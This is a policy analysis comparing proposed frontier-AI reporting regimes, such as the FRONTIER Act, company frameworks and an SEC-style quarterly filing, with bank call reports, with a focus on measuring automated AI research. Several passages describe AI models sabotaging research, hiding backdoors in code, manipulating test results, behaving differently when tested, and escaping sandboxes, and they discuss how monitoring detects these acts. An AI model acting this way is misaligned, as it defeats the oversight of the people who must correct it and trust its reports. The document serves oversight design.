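Several groups supported the bill despite such concerns. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Purser praised its narrower limits on state law but asked for further improvements. The consumer group Public Knowledge argued that frontier AI needs binding rules during development as well as after release, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

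### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Both companies published federal frameworks in June 2026, before the public knew about the summer's breaches. Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and more often if AI progress speeds up. Each report would describe what the company's models can do in four areas: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. It would also explain how much risk remains after safeguards and what has changed since the last report. It would cover every model the company offers to customers, plus any internal model that is substantially riskier.

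These reports would come half as often as the FRONTIER Act's summaries but contain much more. The public would see them, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review. Readers should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about risk as someone with all the company's information. That is a demanding standard, and the company would still decide what to redact, although the evaluator could object. Each year, the company would also certify that it had followed its safety framework, and the ban on false statements would cover all required disclosures.

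Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A startup above the training threshold would have to report once its AI research spending passed $1 billion a year, even if it had no sales.

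The proposal is weaker on incidents. Companies would have 15 days to report them, and loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury. Neither of OpenAI's summer breaches would clearly have qualified. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also opposes replacing state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reproduces with comments, includes public transparency reports, yearly audits and periodic technical assessments by government-certified organizations. The assessments would cover the most capable internal models, the company's monitoring and its progress toward self-improving AI. Developers would share measurements of that progress with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. In principle, officials would learn more about internal research this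 way than from a summary of catastrophic risk.

But OpenAI left out most of what is needed to turn these duties into a filing requirement. Khan notes that the transparency reports need a defined list of contents, a schedule, a place to file them and someone to settle disputes over redactions. She also recommends giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy. There is no agreed way to measure progress toward self-improving AI, and CAISI would develop one together with the companies it measures.

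The blueprint's incident reports would cover only "deployed models". A research model in a hacking test and an internal agent studying medical spending would probably not count as deployed. OpenAI later asked California to cover such models.

### Incident reports without a regular filing

A narrower House bill would require reports only when certain events occur. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, in consultation with developers and other experts. It would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant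 committee chairs about the most serious incidents.

Including dangerous capabilities is valuable because a company can discover one before anything goes wrong. If an internal model suddenly became able to break into well-defended networks, the government would hear about it within a week instead of at the end of the quarter. But officials would learn nothing about a company that hadn't crossed a threshold or hadn't tested for one. The thresholds may also take years to settle. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

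### An industry body modeled on FINRA

Another proposal is for an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA writes rules, examines its member firms and fines them. The firms fund FINRA and send it standard financial reports on a regular schedule.

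An AI body with similar powers could design a detailed form and revise it without a new act of Congress. It could also pay experts more than the government can. But developers would fund, and might help run, the organization that judges them. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single firm pays for much of it, whereas a body with five members would depend heavily on each of them. A government agency would therefore need the power to see the filings, approve the questions and take over if the body failed to act.

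### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

| Proposal | Regular reports | Incident deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Quarterly summaries, six-monthly assessments, yearly audits and registration | 72 hours | Introduced, not enacted; Trahan has revised it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | None | 7 days | Introduced, not enacted |
| Anthropic's framework | Public risk reports every six months, yearly certification | 15 days | Company proposal |
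| OpenAI's blueprint | Yearly audits; technical assessments at no stated interval | None stated | Company proposal |
| FINRA-style body | Would depend on its rules | Would depend on its rules | Proposal |

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its session ends in early January will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

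Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revision may also have changed the July text's reporting duties. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which leaked in October. It is unclear whether anyone in Congress will introduce it.

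Two rival bills appeared around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. These evaluators could see a change in internal use as it happened, without waiting for a quarterly summary. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect. Neither bill would override stronger state laws, nor would Trahan's revision.

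The White House is also acting without a new statute. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The administration already reviews advanced models before release, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize this practice. The administration has not published a filing form for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether every company has to answer the same questions.

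## Proposals for reporting internal use and automated research

California requires large developers to summarize their assessments of the risks of internal use, and the FRONTIER Act would introduce a similar duty nationally. Neither text lists the questions a company must answer. Proposals published in 2026 suggest questions, mostly about AI research automation, which could speed up every other danger officials worry about.

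In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the employees claimed in their letter that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. To slow such research, a government would first need to know how much of it was happening.

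### One internal-use report for several laws

New York's law and the EU's code of practice also address risks from internal use, so a developer could write one report that satisfied all three sets of rules. The developer would prepare a new report whenever it gave its staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that the model was safe to use. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, so a report due only at release would have come too late to address risks during that period.

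The report would have to cover two threats. The model might misbehave on its own, for example by inserting a hidden flaw into its successor's code. Or someone with access might misuse it, whether an employee, a contractor or an outsider with a stolen login. Questions about means, motive and opportunity suit both threats.

| | The model misbehaves | An insider misuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could the model sabotage research or hide what it is doing? | What could a person do with the model that they couldn't do alone? |
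| Motive | Do tests show a tendency to deceive or disobey? | How does the company vet the people with access? |
| Opportunity | What can the model change without approval, and what monitors it? | Who can use which version, and who would notice misuse? |

A strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another. For example, a model may have the means to commit sabotage but little opportunity, because it can't change any code without careful human review. Evidence about motive is the least reliable. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave accordingly, so evaluations may make a model look more trustworthy than it is.

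An employee's motives are even harder to test. A company can check people's backgrounds, but a report about insiders has to rely mainly on who can use which model and who monitors that use. Suppose a developer gives 3,000 employees access to an unreleased model. It switches off the safeguards for 200 of them so they can study how the model writes malware, and exempts them from monitoring because their work would trigger constant alarms. The company could truthfully report that it monitors 93% of users, even though the unmonitored 7% could do the most damage.

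The report should give separate figures for each version of the model. It should also give the number of people who can change an agent's permissions or delete its logs, and state whether any of them could do so alone. That number should include senior managers, because rules for junior staff give little protection against a small group at the top if the head of research can order the monitoring team to exempt a project. Counts would be less useful to a spy than names or a description of gaps in the controls.

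In a report like this, a company makes its case for one model at one time. Officials need measurements to follow a trend, because they couldn't learn from such a report whether the company's AI did twice as much research this quarter as last quarter. Two companies could also make equally persuasive cases in terms too different to compare.

### Measuring how much research AI does

Chan and colleagues are concerned with two effects of automating AI research. It could speed up AI progress, perhaps bringing dangerous abilities before the defenses against them. It could also widen the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. For example, the gap grows if agents produce five times as much code and people check the same amount. But automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them continuously,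 which human employees would not accept. The paper proposes 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects.

The most familiar measures are test scores on research tasks, such as reproducing the results of a published paper. Companies already publish many of these scores, and they can give early warning, since a model has to be able to do research before a company can rely on it for research. But tests leave out much of what makes research hard, such as unclear goals and coordination between projects. Answers can also leak into a model's training data. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't register further progress. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that point on all of Anthropic's hacking tests.

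Surveys ask researchers how much faster they work with AI, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Surveys are easy to run, but people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of that task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers, so the survey could miss the largest gains.

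Software could instead record how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to directing agents and checking their output would be strong evidence of automation, and the same data would show how much time people spend on oversight. But the software would miss thinking that researchers do away from the computer, and employees may object to the monitoring.

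A company could also take a random sample of the code, analyses and training logs that AI produced, record how carefully people reviewed each item, and count the defects found later. Chan and colleagues consider this a direct measure of the oversight gap, but it is one of their most laborious metrics. Companies might also disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a scientific paper, and "human review" could range from a quick glance at one company to a detailed audit at another.

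A simpler option is for developers to list what agents may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. The list would describe a company's policy, which may differ from its practice. For example, a policy may require human approval, but a manager who approves 200 requests in an afternoon has probably not reviewed them carefully.

Headcount is another possible measure of automation, but hiring could keep rising until automation is almost complete, because AI makes each person's remaining work more valuable. If a company does produce the same research with half the staff, it has probably automated a lot of it.

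Any measure of the share of work that AI does has a similar weakness. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of that work 100 times as fast. The project now takes 10.9 days, 10 of them spent on work that AI can't yet do, such as choosing a direction. If AI then takes over the rest at the same speed, the project takes one day. Officials who saw only AI's share of the work rise from 90% to 100% might think that little had changed, even though research had become almost 11 times as fast.

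### Four measures for confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, and they name four of the 14 metrics as promising candidates:

- the use of AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI tries to subvert research
- the distribution of compute between different activities
- the capital share, or compute as a percentage of all research spending.

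The paper gives no overall reason for choosing these four metrics, but its notes on each one suggest an explanation. Companies tend to publish flattering test scores and survey results voluntarily, and outsiders can estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn. The four metrics would reveal strategy, resources or failures that a company would rather hide from competitors and customers. Officials are unlikely to receive that information regularly unless they require it and can keep it secret. Defect tracking is also sensitive, but it may have been left out because it takes much more work. It is less clear why the list of permissions was left out, since it is sensitive and fairly easy to compile.

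To measure AI's role in high-stakes decisions, a company could attach a short survey to the form that managers already complete when they approve a training run, divide compute between teams or release a model. The survey would ask whether AI proposed the options, analyzed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. It would also ask managers to rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. Managers may not want to admit how much they relied on a model. The yes-or-no questions are probably harder to misreport than the rating, because other employees would know whether AI drafted the memo.

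Subversion includes sabotaging experiments, hiding backdoors in code and manipulating test results. For each incident, the company would record what the AI attempted, what it was working on, how the company detected the attempt, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. These can be hard to tell apart because a model's stated reasoning may be misleading.

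A count of incidents also depends on how many the company catches. Another of the 14 metrics helps estimate that share. The company instructs a model to subvert research in a copy of its real working environment and records how often its monitoring detects the attempt. Suppose company A reports 12 incidents and catches 60% of attempts in the test, while company B reports six and catches 10%. If real attempts are as easy to catch as the staged ones, A had about 20 and B about 60. The estimate is rough, because a model told to subvert research may behave differently from one that does so unprompted. Even so, officials who saw only the incident counts would worry about the wrong company. A government that collects the number of incidents should also collect the detection rate, although the paper doesn't include it among the four.

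The third measure divides a company's compute among pretraining, later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. Growth in internal inference could mean that agents are doing more research, or just that the company is growing, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the compute that serves customers. If internal inference doubles from 10 units to 20 while customer use doubles from 40 to 80, the ratio stays at one to four. If customer use stays at 40, the ratio rises to one to two, which is better evidence of automation. The ratio could still miss an increase in automation, because if engineers halve the compute that internal agents need for each task, the agents can do twice as much research with the same compute.

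Companies probably track compute closely already, because it is expensive and large training runs need hardware reserved months ahead. Sorting it into categories would be harder. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model uses inference to attempt many tasks, and one company might count that compute as training while another counts it as internal inference. A government form would need rules for such cases.

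The capital share is the easiest to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute for research, $3 billion on research staff and $1 billion on other research costs. Its capital share is 60%. If AI lets it cut staff spending by a third, the share rises to 67%. But if chip prices rise by 50% and nothing else changes, the share rises to 69%. A chip shortage that raised prices this much would therefore increase the capital share more than automation that cut staff spending by a third. A very large training run could also raise the share without any change in who does the research. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which shows whether the extra money went to training or inference.

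Officials might receive some of this only as industry-wide totals or averages. This would make companies more willing to report, but it could hide what officials most need to know, which is whether one company differs sharply from the rest. If four companies devote 10% of their compute to internal inference and a fifth devotes 60%, officials would see only the average of 20%. Averages also give companies limited secrecy in such a small industry, since the fifth company could subtract its own figure and work out that its rivals average 10%.

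All four measures describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that officials may have much less time to respond by the time the figures look alarming. They acknowledge that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and suggest that independent groups check the figures or collect some of them directly.

### Why published figures don't compare

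Developers already publish some figures about research automation, but each chooses its own measure. Chan and colleagues report that Alphabet, on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, said AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 included an internal survey asking whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. There is no way to convert between a share of code and opinions from a survey.

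The companies' safety frameworks don't share a unit either. Chan and colleagues describe Anthropic's threshold for research automation as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A model could plausibly cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's, because researchers with excellent assistants may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

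Even simple percentages can conflict. Suppose that in one month a company's research engineers complete 1,000 tasks. They give 600 to agents, which finish 300 without help, while people step in to finish the other 300. People do the remaining 400 themselves, with AI writing much of the code. A reviewer checks half of the 300 tasks that agents finished alone. The company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

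| What the company measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written by AI (assumed) | 80% |
| Tasks given to agents that they finished without help | 50% |
| All tasks that agents finished without help | 30% |
| All tasks that agents finished without help or human review | 15% |

Four companies in exactly this position could each choose a different row, and readers would probably conclude that the first was far ahead of the fourth.

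The trend in a company's success rate can also mislead, because engineers may give agents more and harder tasks as the agents improve. If agents finish 300 of 600 tasks alone one month and 400 of 900 the next, the success rate falls from 50% to 44%, although the agents finish a third more tasks alone. A company could publish the success rate to appear cautious or the total to impress investors. Officials would need both figures, with fixed definitions of "task", "help" and "review".

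### A quarterly filing modeled on the SEC's forms

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make reporting such figures compulsory and uniform. Rocco notes in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* that the group released the blueprint soon after security incidents involving AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

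The blueprint borrows from two forms that companies listed on US stock markets file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Form 10-Q is a quarterly financial report. Form 8-K announces important events between those reports, usually within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) had already used securities law as a model, arguing that standard disclosures could build trust in AI as they had in financial markets. But SEC reporting mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, and a privately owned developer can also train frontier models.

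The new filing would cover any company that has trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. It has no revenue test, so unlike the quarterly summaries in California's law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it would cover a startup with no sales.

Automated AI research is one of five risks that developers' safety frameworks would have to cover, alongside weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and the only one with its own quarterly filing. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for this filing. Faster research could worsen the other four risks and outpace the government's safety standards. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so officials should start collecting data while people still understand the work. Finally, nobody knows whether automated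 research will lead to runaway progress or stall, and companies hold the best evidence but have reasons to keep it private.

The group's disclosure proposal drew press coverage in late October 2026. It would require major developers to report whether and how much they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers at the time. Clayton, a former SEC chair, would know disclosure forms well. Every frontier developer would presumably report using its own AI, so the value of the filing depends on how it measures the amount.

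#### Measures that an auditor can check

The blueprint divides the quarterly disclosures into four categories, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. Congress would set the categories in law, and the regulator would write the detailed definitions and deadlines. The regulator could then revise the questions as research changes, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law.

In each category, a company would report figures that an auditor could check, above all the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. It could supplement these figures, but not replace them, with its own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the agents saved. Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks in a quarter, and engineers think each would have taken a person between one and five working days. At eight hours a day, the agents saved between 80,000 and 400,000 hours. An auditor cannot determine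 the right figure, because nobody did the tasks by hand, but can compare the reported compute with the records of the machines that ran the agents.

The records won't be enough to determine which work was autonomous. An agent might run for ten hours and stop once to ask a person to choose between two options. If one company counts all ten hours as autonomous and another counts none, their figures will be as hard to compare as the ones they publish now. Much of the filing's value would depend on the regulator's definitions.

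Companies would also have to report how much people check. The blueprint asks for review-sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined, alongside a test of whether oversight is meaningful. Under that test:

- people can and do step in before an AI's work becomes part of larger projects
- the amount and speed of the work leave supervisors enough time to assess each action properly
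- supervisors have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
- review procedures keep autonomous decisions under real human control.

The second condition is especially important for the sampling rate. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 code changes a week and ten reviewers, working 40 hours each, check 20% of them. The reviewers have 12 minutes for each change they check. If the agents make 50,000 changes a week a quarter later and the same reviewers still check 20%, they have less than two and a half minutes for each. Reporting the number of changes and the hours of review would reveal the problem without relying on anyone's opinion of what is meaningful.

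#### Notice of a sudden change

A company would also have to file within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The notice would give the auditable measures and any safety steps the change triggered under the company's own framework. If a new model let a company hand most of its experiments to agents on April 20, officials would hear about it that month instead of the summer.

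The blueprint is inconsistent about when the four days start. In its text they run from the company's discovery of the change, but in its summary table they run from the change itself, so a company could miss the deadline before it knew anything had happened. Even the version in the text is stricter than the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents, where the deadline runs from the day a company decides that an incident is material, which gives its lawyers some room to deliberate.

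The blueprint doesn't set a number for a material change. A clear trigger might be a rise of ten percentage points in the share of compute going to autonomous work since the last filing. A company whose share rose by one point a week would reach it after ten weeks. If the rule instead compared each week with the week before, the same company would never have to send a notice, and officials would see the 13-point rise only at the end of the quarter. A compute trigger would also miss changes in what agents do, such as beginning to decide which experiments to run, unless the regulator listed such changes separately.

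#### Secrecy and honest answers

The filings on automated research would be confidential, unlike listed companies' 10-Qs, which are public and which investors can sue over if they contain false statements. The filings would be exempt from freedom of information requests and protected by appropriate security controls. Companies would publish summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight, which the blueprint describes as less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would publish a combined report on the industry each year.

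Investors and journalists could not question the full filings, so officials would have to. Developers would have to keep internal records, and the regulator could examine a company whose filing raised concerns or send an accredited private examiner. It could penalize companies for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records. The bank evidence suggests that these powers would matter as much as the reporting form, since troubled banks often corrected their figures only after examiners visited.

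The blueprint would also protect companies that find and correct their own mistakes in good faith, and it would bar penalties "for a truthful disclosure alone". These protections partly address the worry that reporting duties discourage companies from testing. A company also couldn't avoid reporting by choosing not to measure, because it would have to report review rates and keep the records behind them.

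The protection doesn't cover broken promises that a filing reveals. Suppose a company's framework promises that people will review 10% of autonomous code changes, and its filing truthfully reports a rate of 1%. The regulator couldn't punish the company for reporting the figure, but it could punish the company for breaking the promise. The company's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less in its framework. Full immunity would remove that incentive, but it would also let a company ignore its framework as long as it admitted this every quarter. The blueprint proposes that the government set minimum standards for the frameworks, so that a company couldn't lower its promises below a fixed level.

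## How the AI rules compare with a call report

The table compares five AI reporting schemes with nine features of the bank call report. The FRONTIER Act column describes the July 2026 text, and the last column describes the quarterly filing on automated research that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed.

| Feature | Commerce proposal (2024) | California's SB 53 | EU act and code | FRONTIER Act | ARI filing |
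|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | Partly: fixed topics, but questions sent later | No | Partly: standard form for model documentation | Optional: officials may set formats | Partly: four categories in law, details from the regulator |
| Fixed dates | Yes, four a year | No: companies can choose their own schedule | Partly: a six-month cycle for each model | Partly: every three months unless officials agree otherwise | Quarterly |
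| Nil returns | Yes, for seven quarters | No | No | No | Not stated, but every company would report its figures |
| Signature of a company officer | No | No | No | No: only auditors and verifiers sign | No |
| Edit checks | Completeness only | No | No | No | None specified |
| Comparison between firms | Limited | Very limited | Limited: different dates | Possible if officials set a format | Yes, through uniform measures |
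| Publication | No | Not the quarterly summary | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Not the quarterly summary | Summaries of one category |
| Penalties for false filing | None of its own; other federal laws apply | Up to $1 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million a day for some reports, but not the summary | Yes, amount not set |
| Examiners who can verify | Power to inspect, but no examination program | No | Officials can evaluate models and demand records | Private auditors and verifiers | Government examiners, perhaps joined by private ones |

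All five schemes use training compute to decide which companies to cover, and all start with what the company reports about itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in US states and abroad, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. This consensus may help explain the gaps in the table, because rules built around frameworks tend to require more description and fewer figures.

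No scheme requires a company officer to sign the periodic filing, although signing would take almost no effort. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a verifier's lead partner to certify that an assessment is accurate and omits nothing material, but it doesn't require the same of the developer's executives. Developers already have people who could sign. Companies can satisfy the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, by making an executive responsible for monitoring risk, as long as that person doesn't also run research or product development. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must normally share employees' anonymous safety concerns with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer who had just read those concerns would be very unlikely to sign a misleading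 summary by accident.

The AI rules also lack edit checks. The closest equivalent is in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have let officials keep returning an incomplete answer until the company completed it. That process would have caught missing answers but not wrong numbers. The FRONTIER Act requires a machine-readable format for the public reports that accompany new models, but not for the quarterly summary.

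The only standard form in force is the EU's Model Documentation Form. Officials receive it only on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The FRONTIER Act might not produce a detailed form, since its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's power to write rules as "narrow".

The schemes also treat careless errors differently. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines when a developer negligently supplies incorrect information. California excuses a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, while the two federal proposals would mainly punish companies that knew a statement was false. Bank regulators can fine banks even for inadvertent errors, which gives banks a reason to check their figures before filing.

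The two federal proposals differ sharply on examination. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a government team at each developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. If private examiners joined later, their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no developer could provide more than a set share of an examiner's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire verifiers, who would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a lenient verifier would face little legal risk.

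### How far the bank analogy holds

Supervisors can compare banks with one another largely because more than 4,000 file call reports, including many of similar size and business. With only a handful of frontier developers, an unusual figure may mean that one company is taking more risk, or only that it has a different business. The number of developers may grow slowly. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but one developer can train many models, so the number of companies will grow less. Officials will have to rely mainly on comparing each developer with its own past, which requires stable definitions.

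Banks also hold similar assets, such as mortgages, that have a value in dollars. But two AI models trained with the same compute may have very different abilities and safeguards.

Double-entry bookkeeping makes a bank's omissions easier to find because every transaction appears in two places. A bank that leaves a $27 million loan off its books must also account for the missing $27 million in cash. A developer that leaves out a training run has no similar gap to explain if the form asks only about training runs, but it would if the form also asked for total computing capacity. Edit checks require a quantity that adds up, which can be computing instead of dollars. For example, a company with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, can perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter. If the uses it reports add up to 6 × 10^26, the remaining 1.8 × 10^26 could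 be idle time and repairs, or a run large enough to cross the US threshold.

A bank's capital ratio compares the money available to absorb losses with the assets that might lose value. Nobody can combine a score on a hacking test, three attempts at sabotage and a weak monitoring system into a similar measure of risk for an AI developer. Banking's advantage here is limited, however, because failing banks' capital figures have often been badly wrong. Officials can still collect figures on operations, hours, dates and counts of events, even though there is no common unit for combining them into a single safety ratio.

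Fixed dates, nil returns, signatures and penalties would work as well for five AI developers as for 4,000 banks. Examination might even be easier, since placing ten permanent examiners at each developer would take a staff of 50, though hiring them would be hard.

Banks also accept supervision in return for a charter and deposit insurance, and can lose both. Most AI rules give developers nothing comparable that they could lose. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory registration comes closest.

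### Is quarterly too often?

In September 2025, President Trump proposed that listed companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) drew a lesson for AI from this proposal, calling for "disclosure depth over disclosure frequency". Strauss and colleagues developed the argument a month later, saying that fixed dates encourage companies to plan decisions around the reporting calendar and may delay important news until the next filing. They would rather have companies report an AI incident within four business days if a reasonable investor would care about it, and describe once a year how they manage AI. One of the four, Tim O'Reilly, discloses an investment in the Long Term Stock Exchange, whose proposal to end mandatory quarterly reports may have prompted Trump's.

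One study examined 7,856 AI-related event filings that 1,741 companies made with the SEC between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals and contracts for computing power, and few mentioned safety. A language model classified about two-thirds as positive news. In 2024, more than half of the 500 largest US companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports, but a separate academic study found much of the text superficial.

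The 7,856 filings are good evidence that companies write little of value about AI risk when nobody tells them what to include. They are weaker evidence against quarterly reporting, because they were event reports, the kind Strauss and colleagues want more of. Companies could largely decide what was important enough to report, and they mostly reported good news. A dedicated item for AI incidents would help, but whether a company had to report an incident would still depend on whether investors care about it. An agent that escapes from a sandbox and does no damage may not affect a company's profits. Investors might even welcome the news that AI had taken over most of a company's research.

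Slow changes, such as a developer gradually handing its research to AI, are the main reason to report often, because an annual report could arrive many months after the change. SB 53 also shows why detail matters, since its quarterly summary can be nearly empty. Frequency and detail conflict only if each filing takes a lot of writing. A company that already records its computing use can report the totals every quarter and explain its safety practices once a year. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, urged Commerce to keep quarterly filings and expand their coverage of red-teaming and safety practices.

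### Publication and the danger of theft

In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini makes the case for publication by pointing out that a mid-sized listed software company must disclose its auditors, directors, executive pay and major contracts, while a far larger private AI developer need not. Size alone doesn't trigger SEC reporting. A private company must generally register once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Moini would add triggers such as revenue or valuation, so that a developer would have to publish audited accounts even if its shares weren't listed on an exchange.

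Moini also considers securities law the wrong tool for AI safety, and officials would learn little from financial accounts about what a model can do. But they could use the accounts to check a confidential filing. If a company's audited spending on computing doubled while the operations it reported stayed the same, officials would have a reason to ask why.

Publishing the safety filing itself is riskier, because it could reveal training plans or ways to evade a company's monitoring. Regulators could publish some items immediately and others only once the models they describe are obsolete. Banking has a precedent for treating items differently, because the agencies once withheld figures on recent late payments.

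Confidential reporting puts several companies' secrets in one place, a danger that commenters on the Commerce proposal raised. A careless leak can do as much damage as espionage. California's attorney general once collected the names of charities' major donors under a policy of confidentiality, and nearly 2,000 of those lists ended up on the office's public website.

Officials can reduce the danger of theft by collecting less. A thief would gain far more from a model's weights than from its developer's quarterly compute total, and regulators don't need the weights to review a report. The most sensitive records can stay at the company. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets developers require compliance auditors to read documents on the premises and lets them restrict the auditors' notes and copies. But officials who have only the totals depend on the company to preserve the records behind them,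 so the law must require it to do so.

The July text expressly exempts verifiers' assessments from freedom of information requests, but not the quarterly summaries. The general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably cover much of what the summaries contain, though perhaps only after a dispute over each request.

### Cost and box-ticking

The direct cost would be small for the companies covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal would apply only to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training models. If the filing took 1,000 hours a year, three times Commerce's 2024 estimate for its own rule, and each hour cost $200, the total would be $200,000, or 0.2% of the smallest covered training budget. The demand on researchers' time is a more serious concern, because those who can answer questions about dangerous capabilities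 are often the ones who test for them.

The Center for Data Innovation is more concerned about imposing reporting duties on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It calls these duties a "compliance tax" and warns that a fixed compute threshold will cover more such developers each year. Spending tests exclude the smallest companies, and regulators can raise thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's scheme would also end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part first.

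Filings that are easy to prepare can still be useless. SEC staff have repeatedly had to write to companies asking for specifics about AI, and safety reports could become just as vague if developers copy last quarter's paragraphs under a new date. The EU code provides a modest defense by requiring each updated model report to include a changelog describing what the developer changed and why, so officials can see at once if nothing changed. Stock phrases are harder to use where a form asks for numbers, but a company can copy old numbers forward too. Staff who read the filings and ask questions are probably a better defense than any instruction on the form.

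### When companies manage the measure

When a number has consequences, people try to improve it, whether or not they improve what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Banks did this when they enlarged their deposits for a day, as did Silicon Valley Bank when it changed the assumptions in its risk models.

AI developers would have similar opportunities. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a developer can distill a large model, training a smaller one to imitate it, and get much of the same ability for a fraction of the compute. A law that counted only the compute used to train the smaller model would not cover that model. A company that wanted to report less of its work as autonomous could have an employee click "approve" once an hour. The agents would do the same research, but the company might count it as supervised.

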